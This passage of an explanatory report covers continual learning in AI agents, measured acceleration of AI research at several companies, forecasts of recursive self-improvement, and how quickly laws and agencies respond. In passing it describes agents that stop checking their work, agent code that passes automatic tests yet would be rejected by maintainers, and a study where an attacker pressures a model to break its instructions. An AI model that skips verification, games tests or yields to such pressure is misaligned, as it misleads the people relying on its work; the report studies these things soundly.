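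Agents that relied on records alone also became careless. They sensibly spent less time finding their way around, but they often stopped checking their work too. In the database tasks, they increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first. Weight updates restored much of this checking. In one task, the agent had to split an electricity bill and request payment from each roommate. With records alone (kept here whether or not the attempt had succeeded), it checked the finished requests in 1 of 16 attempts, and 10 attempts succeeded. With both records and weight updates, it checked them in 7 of 16 attempts, and all 16 succeeded.

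In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found a large advantage for updating a model's weights. In their test, an attacker tried to talk a model with 8 billion weights into breaking its instructions, and changed tactics as the model improved. The model resisted 27.2% of the time with no learning, 24.1% with earlier examples in its context and 75.2% with the best method of updating its weights. That method also caused about half as much forgetting as the examples. But in the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the same method left the model slightly worse on average than no learning.

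The kind of lesson may explain the difference. An agent can look up the name of a database table in a record of earlier work, but resisting pressure is more of a habit, and examples of it may not be enough to change how a model behaves. This is a guess based on two studies of small models. The studies also chose their examples differently, and Fallah and colleagues tested only one kind of task.

The method Fallah and colleagues used has a practical advantage for products because it needs only one attempt at each task. The reinforcement learning that Mirtaheri and colleagues used compares several attempts at the same task, which is easy in a simulator. But a real customer usually brings a problem once, and the agent can't rewind the conversation. Fallah and colleagues therefore trained on single attempts and reused each one for many updates. Reusing them helped up to a point, but then the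 data became too old and training broke down, as it could in Dota.

Notes have less capacity than weights. Some models can take in about 2 million tokens of context at once, or roughly 25 novels. If a thousand copies each wrote one 100-token lesson an hour, they would fill that context in less than a day. They would also have to reread the notes for every task, whereas a trained skill takes up no context.

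Searching for a few relevant notes saves space but creates other problems. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns that a rule from one kind of programming task can end up in the instructions for another. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds that searches return more irrelevant or misleading material as the store grows. Summarising is also risky, and Tablan and colleagues cite a study in which it lost 60% of the stored facts. But a person can read and delete a bad note, which isn't possible with a bad habit spread across billions of weights.

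Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, found that simple methods can beat elaborate ones. In one of their six sets of tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, whose tables change names halfway through. To separate learning from existing ability, they ran each system with and without its accumulated experience and calculated

(score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

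The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement. ACE, which maintains a written playbook, achieved 8.6% and cost the most. Agents often held on to early mistakes after feedback showed they were wrong. These models all predate June 2026, and newer ones may learn better.

### Do the gains add up?

A product that learns continually is much more valuable if each improvement builds on the last. The *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels. An agent must pass one level to unlock the next, which is a new assignment that draws on earlier work. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even though it could revise each failed answer once after feedback.

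These figures don't show how much the agent learned. A system that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each level would do almost as well, passing about 46% of all levels and completing 24% of the tasks. The later levels may be harder, so a constant pass rate could hide some improvement.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested repeated improvement more directly. It compared three programs, called optimisers, that rewrite an agent's instructions or the code around it without changing the model's weights. Each optimiser first improved the agent on 12 difficult computing tasks, then had a second round with those tasks and 10 new ones.

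| Optimiser | First 12 tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, before round two | All 22 tasks, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA's instructions grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round, mostly with lessons about particular tasks that didn't help with new tasks. Meta Harness made more general changes that worked well on the new tasks, but its second round brought no further improvement. Only RELAI-VCL did well on the new tasks and then improved further. It rejects any change that makes the agent fail at something it could already do, and Wang and colleagues think this also filters out changes that help only with particular tasks.

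The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers work for the company behind RELAI-VCL, and the agent attempted each task only twice. Across all 22 tasks, RELAI-VCL improved from 32 to 34 successes out of 44 attempts in the second round, and GEPA also finished with 32. Before that round, GEPA had only one fewer success than the agent with no optimiser. Two rounds are also very few for a product that keeps learning, since a five-hour loop like Composer's could run more than 400 times in three months.

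## Measurements and forecasts: whether faster learning speeds up AI progress

A company that retrains its coding agent every five hours gets a slightly better agent, but forecasts of very rapid AI progress depend on a longer chain of events. A developer trains a model to do research tasks, and every copy immediately has the skill. Many copies then work as researchers, their discoveries improve the next model, and that model is even better at research.

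The evidence gets weaker along this chain. Copying a skill is routine and takes minutes. Companies have measured how often their agents complete research tasks, but mostly on tasks that take a person a few hours. Outside evaluators have estimated how much agents speed up one company's progress, but other explanations fit much of the data. That each round will speed up the next is still an assumption, and whether it holds depends heavily on what research needs besides researchers.

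Extra practice can also speed up AI progress, since a model given far more reinforcement learning can improve a lot even if people designed all the training. Much of the disagreement about recent measurements is over whether research done by AIs or extra practice explains them.

### Ten thousand agents in 88 hours

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The computer-checked proof shows that they can, because the fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

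The agents worked a total of 880,000 hours if they all ran the whole time. A mathematician who works 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many. The compression factor is 10,000 if each agent works at human speed, and higher if it works faster.

How much using 10,000 agents helped depends on the kind of search. If the agents were in effect making independent attempts, 1,000 of them would have needed ten times as long, or about five weeks. If each step of the proof depended on the one before, 1,000 might have finished almost as quickly.

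The 88-hour figure also excludes earlier human work, and people disagree about how much there was. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started from a promising idea that took people much longer than 88 hours to find.

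Running many agents doesn't change their weights, so this example illustrates capacity more than learning. Mathematics also suits a large search unusually well, because a proof checker can reject thousands of wrong attempts with little compute. But if 10,000 agents each propose a new way to train a model, finding out which ideas work may take 10,000 training runs.

### Agents at work inside the companies

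OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. In October, they completed 46% of the tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These percentages don't translate directly into faster research. Suppose a researcher hands over ten three-hour tasks and spends half an hour checking each result. At a 46% success rate, the researcher still has to do 5.4 tasks by hand, so the work takes about 21 hours instead of 30, a speed-up of 1.4 times. The speed-up would be 2.7 times at 79%, but only 1.1 times at 25%. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, so the figures are weak evidence about the work they keep.

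The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, puts the highest use at $23,000 a day. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds that the value of this use has recently doubled about once a month. Another year of monthly doubling would take the median researcher's use to nearly $10 million a day, so the trend can't last much longer. The trend also measures an input to research, and discoveries may not grow as fast.

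Measures of output have problems too. METR's *Notes*, research updates from an organisation that evaluates AI models, include a March 2026 test of code changes written by agents. All the changes had passed automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. A verifier that checks only whether code works can therefore make agents look more useful than they are.

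Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July that on standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. If coding took half of a researcher's time, and each useful piece of code still required the same amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the output of useful code. An eightfold increase therefore means either that extra code can partly replace other kinds of work or that much of it is worth less. A reader of Kwa's post thought that teams now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

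Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work are higher but are weaker evidence. In July, METR (2026) listed self-reported gains of about fourfold at Anthropic and about twofold in its own research, and noted that both figures originally came with warnings to interpret them cautiously. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and for the vagueness and framing of its questions.

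### A doubling at Anthropic, none at Google

METR tried to measure AI progress itself instead of researchers' productivity. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

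METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models.

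The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) doesn't explain it. METR tentatively estimates that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors more important in late 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check this estimate.

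If AI assistance has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation assumes that progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

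Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives both equal importance, the rate of discovery is

*R* = √(*L* × *C*)

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *C* is the computing power for experiments. With *C* fixed, making discoveries three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a required speed-up in algorithms of two to three times, which gives four to nine times the labour. The easiest ideas have probably already gone, so Cotra settles on about ten times, and points out that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

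The match relies partly on staff estimates, the kind of evidence that METR warns about. The calculation also uses a formula that nobody has tested at this scale and assumes that AI researchers caused the doubling.

In a recent comment on METR's assessment, nostalgebraist (2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*) suggests that METR may have measured a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. Progress at the industry's leading edge roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025.

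This explains the timing of Anthropic's acceleration well, but it less clearly explains why the fast pace has continued, which METR attributes mainly to AI. METR's reasons for thinking that AI had become the main cause are redacted, so readers can't settle the question from the public assessment.

Google DeepMind measured no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's October 2026 report, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

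The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the recent gains. The difference could mean that AI became much more useful to the company within a month, but an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured index. Both statements might also be true if AI help replaced other sources of progress that were running out.

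### OpenAI's sudden gains in prediction

Another measurement leaves out reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better.

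Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, about seven times faster. With loss measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

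Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can't directly explain the change. (It could contribute indirectly if OpenAI pretrains new models on text that older models wrote.) This makes it harder to attribute every recent acceleration to delayed benefits of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that AI researchers found the improvements.

In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter called gw (2026) proposes an ordinary explanation for part of the steep line, which is that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power that its earlier models had not exploited. This fits a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quoted by the news site The Decoder, that GPT-5.5 was the result of a two-year research effort. If gw is right,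 the slope should get shallower once OpenAI has caught up.

The measurement may also have flaws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, so the change could hide some early progress and exaggerate the break. The change couldn't by itself make the loss start falling faster in 2026.

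In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Pachocki still thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with contributions from AI, could come as early as 2027.

### How much comes from practice

The loss figures do help to separate the effects of practice from those of pretraining. Lorica compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3. They scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model, nearly all the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models.

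The wider industry shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the original capability index, found that the best scores began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that leading companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Another Epoch AI analysis found an acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this test may be unlike the tasks that companies were using for practice. If so, practice mostly improved the skills that the models practised, as in several self-play experiments.

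Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the contribution of everything after pretraining by tracking how fast models with public weights improved over time at the same pretraining loss. They improved 52% as fast as the best public models did overall, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. So about half of the progress in these models may come from outside pretraining, mainly from reinforcement learning and other later training. Ivanov warns that this may not hold for the leading companies' private models.

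Even the 52% figure doesn't measure self-play, because it also includes reinforcement learning on practice problems, which developers often collect from people or textbooks. More practice also needs more computing power, so part of the 52% is due to spending.

In pretraining, better data may matter more than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which is tiny by the standards of leading companies. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released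 in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that some of those advanced the state of the art. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has contributed more than computing power to recent gains.

| Source | What changed | Credit to AI research or practice | Credit to other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic's scores rose about twice as fast | About 80% to AI research help, tentatively | Other factors, mostly in late 2025 |
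| Google DeepMind, October | No significant speed-up | None | Computing power and investment, for one above-trend model |
| gw | OpenAI's loss fell seven times faster | None needed | Two years of human research and unused computing power |
| Epoch AI | Best scores rose 90% faster from 2024 | Coincided with more reinforcement learning | No split given |
| Ivanov | Public models improved at a fixed loss | About half of overall progress came after pretraining | The rest, from pretraining |
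| Patel and Han | Small-scale pretraining became more efficient | Not tested | Data 12.0 times, models and methods 3.7 times |
| Kaplan | Claude models became more capable | No separate figure | Mostly algorithms, less from computing power |

None of these sources attributes the recent acceleration to copies that pool what they learn on the job. Data-parallel training makes all of these models possible, but developers were already using it before progress sped up. The evidence for compressed practice is much stronger, though it concerns reinforcement learning in general.

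### What researchers and forecasters expected

Opinion had moved towards expecting rapid progress before most of these measurements came out. In interviews in August and September 2025, 20 of 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly expected AI to turn from an assistant into an independent developer, but disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the best research systems for their own use, so the public might not see the fastest progress as it happened.

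A year later, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Pachocki, warned that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Their paper, from a programme at the University of Cambridge, used some of Anthropic's data, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

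The paper's argument relies more on copying models than on pooling what the copies learn. Once a model can do the work of an expert researcher, one developer could run enough copies to equal a workforce of millions of top researchers. The copies wouldn't need to be trained individually or learn from one another. The paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

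Other forecasters have given earlier and later dates. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model in which AI does 99% of AI research in about 2032. In November, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A straight line through the figures of 1% and 26% also reaches 100% in late 2027. But the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first, and two points aren't enough to tell whether the trend is linear.

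Todd also scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public did worst, along with superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

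Forecasts of research speed have also been too low. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. This record is a good reason to doubt cautious forecasts as well as dramatic ones. But test scores and revenue can rise quickly for years without the self-reinforcing growth that the Cambridge paper describes. A forecaster who was too cautious about FrontierMath could still be right that research will run short of some other input.

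### When more copies stop helping

The case for an explosion in AI progress depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next equally large improvement takes 1.4 times as much work to find. With twice as many researchers, it takes 0.7 times as long. If the first improvement took a year and this pattern continued forever, all the improvements together would take about 3.3 years. If each improvement instead took four times as much work as the last, each would take twice as long as the one before, and progress would slow down.

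METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which feedback of this kind compresses many years of AI progress into months. Fitting decades of progress into a few years would require this feedback to last longer or to spread from AI research to other fields.

The simple calculation counts only researchers. In Cotra's formula, doubling the researchers without adding chips for experiments multiplies the rate of discovery by only √2, or about 1.4. The next improvement takes 1.4 times as much work, so it takes as long as the last one. A shortage of computing power for experiments can therefore make progress steady instead of explosive, even when the number of researchers keeps doubling.

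The formula might overstate how much extra researchers help. It implies that 10,000 times as many of them would make discoveries 100 times as fast on the same chips, but at some point they could only wait for results. On the other hand, better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and better researchers can choose experiments more carefully. Either would weaken the limit that chips place on progress. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, although algorithms have recently contributed more to what the models can do. Researchers that are themselves AIs also run on the same chips their experiments need.

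Some discoveries are useful only with a great deal of computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. If past progress consisted of such methods, it was partly due to the growing size of training runs, and it could slow if that growth stopped. Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small. Companies probably compare new methods with others from only a few months earlier, when training runs were not much smaller, so little of the measured gain would come from the change in size. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

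Some work also has to happen in order. gw mentions outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. If a new generation of models takes nine months of research followed by three months of training, researchers who work ten times as fast cut the total from twelve months to 3.9, so generations arrive about three times as often. Even infinitely fast researchers could only cut it to three months. Extra chips can shorten training only up to a point, because increasing the batch size beyond the critical batch size does little to reduce the number of training steps.

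Developers can avoid part of this wait by improving a model after pretraining, as Cursor does with live updates, or by planning one generation while they train another. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

AI research may speed up more easily than fields that depend on physical tests, because most of its experiments run on computers. The Cambridge paper predicts that automated research will bring medical cures forward by years. AI could find a promising drug sooner, and perhaps find one that works on the first try instead of the fifth. But a trial measuring five-year survival would still have to run for five years after the last patient joined. AI research also has slow physical steps. Millions of automated researchers might design a better chip in a week, but they would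 have to wait for a factory to make it.

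## The record of institutions: how quickly laws, agencies and firms respond

A new law takes time that extra AI researchers can't save, because people have to draft it, debate it and vote on it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Institutions' responses to AI have varied more than this comparison suggests, with some taking years and others only weeks.

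### Laws in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect a year later, but the Commission couldn't fine the developers of those models until August 2026.

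The original timetable also set August 2026 as the start date for most of the rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Under the proposal, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and by August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The job-screening rules would then start more than six and a half years after the law was first proposed.

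California was much quicker. A state senator introduced SB 53, a transparency law for developers of advanced AI, in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But the state took nearly two years if we count from the introduction of a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

The US Congress has moved fast by its own standards on frontier AI (the most advanced models), but it has not passed a law on it. On 23 July 2026, six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after a discussion draft of the larger bill it came from. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this fast for Congress on any subject. Eight weeks later, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Senate proposals ranged from a "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John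 Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. It would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, those measures would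 begin in July 2028.

| Event | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Cursor updates its coding agent | 5 hours |
| OpenAI goes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2 (2025) | 97 days, then 29 days |
| FRONTIER Act, from discussion draft to introduction | 7 weeks |
| SB 53, from introduction to effect | 1 year |
| SAFE AI Act, from passage to most measures | 18 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months |
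| EU AI Act, from proposal to most high-risk rules, as first planned | 5 years 3 months |

The first two rows overstate the gap. A five-hour update changes Cursor's agent very little, and a new version number doesn't always mean a much more capable model. Many laws also don't need to change with every checkpoint. For example, a requirement that a person oversee an employer's job-screening software still applies when the software improves.

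Rules about the models themselves become outdated faster. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, fall below that threshold. From 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

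### Using powers that already exist

The US government acted much faster when it didn't need a new law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. Lawfare reported this in October 2026, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. An executive order that month had described early government access to new models as voluntary and stated that no license was required, but Lawfare concluded that the country now had a licensing system in practice.

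The withdrawal was possible because Anthropic runs every copy of those models or controls who can run them. An operator that can update every copy in minutes can also switch them all off. Nobody can do this to a model whose weights are public, since anyone who has downloaded the file can keep running it.

Acting quickly made the process less open. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders couldn't tell what a model had to do to pass. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says he wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland also supports the power, but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science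 of risk assessment is so immature.

Agencies can also set short deadlines. According to Hashim and colleagues, in the week of 4 December the White House's SI (superintelligence) Force gave frontier developers until 31 December, about four weeks, to hire outside safety auditors. The audits will take longer.

How fast an agency can test models depends on its staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a proposal to require testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release would have real force only if CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Suppose five companies each release a major model every two months, and one team needs two weeks to test a model. The 30 models released each year would need 60 weeks of testing, so the queue would keep growing.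 Funding a second team would clear it, which makes this delay easier to fix than a legislative one, since money can't speed up a vote.

### Halts that someone decided on earlier

Financial markets had to deal with machine speed before AI regulators did. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour, too quickly for officials to meet or write a rule. But the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had already programmed its system to pause trading when orders would have moved prices too far. The pause in the main share-index futures contract lasted five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed, according to the two US market regulators' joint report that September.

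During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, individual shares had no trading pause that applied across the exchanges, and some sold for a cent. Five weeks later, on 10 June, regulators approved a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they replaced this with price bands and tightened the rule for the whole market, so that a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops all share trading for 15 minutes. That happened on four days in March 2020.

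Five weeks is very quick for a new regulation, but it was about a thousand times as long as the crash. Once a rule for halting trading is in place, a computer only has to compare a number with a threshold, because people have already done the slow work of choosing the threshold and agreeing on who may halt trading and when it restarts.

Automatic trading halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts made some investment funds harder for traders to value, because the funds held many of the halted shares. Share prices are also available at every moment, whereas measuring what a new model can do may take weeks. Cursor's automatic tests can block a bad checkpoint within its five-hour cycle, but they check for known faults and may miss a dangerous new ability.

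A fixed waiting period avoids part of this problem because it applies before anyone has the test results. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes one for models that companies use internally. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. The developer may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The auditor can allow early use in an emergency, for example if the developer has a patched model that could counter one already doing damage.

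At five hours per checkpoint, a developer could produce 48 checkpoints during the first ten-day wait. Each would need its own ten-day wait, but the waits could overlap, so the developer could still switch to a newer checkpoint every five hours, as long as the one it used was always at least ten days old. The rule covers a model family once one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait, so a developer couldn't avoid it by improving its model in small steps. The proposal reduces the need for capability tests, but someone still has to decide what "substantially" means and measure whether a checkpoint meets that standard.

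### Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies can also slow themselves down. Amodei first called for slower capability gains in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic would take on its own. The main step, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the company's weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend), and no incident had prompted it.

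The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this delays dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who works there, thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The estimate comes from a simulation of AI research in which better models speed up the research that produces still better models. The forecasters compare when a given capability arrives with and without the delay. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the result is the middle of a wide range.

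The crucial assumption is that only pretraining stops. Researchers keep working with the models they have, and the new model benefits from their findings when training starts in January. The company therefore loses only the extra research that the new model would have made possible during those weeks. Losing two to three days out of 42 is equivalent to research running 5–7% slower for six weeks.

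That explains why the estimated delay is small, but also how it could be too low. If progress depends more on large pretraining runs than on the experiments that continue between them, the real delay could be much closer to six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also says that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would slow the research that the estimate assumes will continue.

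Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate, since a company can give up much of its lead over a rival while hardly changing when the most dangerous systems arrive, especially if the rival doesn't wait. The main purpose of the delay is to reduce risk, and if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the risk falls even if the next model arrives on nearly the same day.

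### Does adoption set the pace?

These comparisons all measure institutions against the speed of AI development, which may be the wrong standard. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that technology changes society only as fast as people and organisations adopt it. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. On this view, a better model every three months doesn't mean legislators have only three months to respond.

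Figures from late 2026 give the argument some support. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey results cited in Fortune's December article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, from November, found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

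These figures count users, so a firm that lets an agent do a day's work counts the same as one that occasionally asks a chatbot for a summary. The figures could stay flat while the amount of work AI does grows quickly. Still, they would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole economy is changing at the speed of AI research.

Cyberattacks are the clearest exception. An attacker who starts using AI can harm a hospital that has never used it. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

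Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's November report *Double Trouble*. In the spring, the regulator had received fewer than 200 a month, or under 7 a day. Investigators think many of the October breaches involved AI, but the count doesn't separate those from the rest, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

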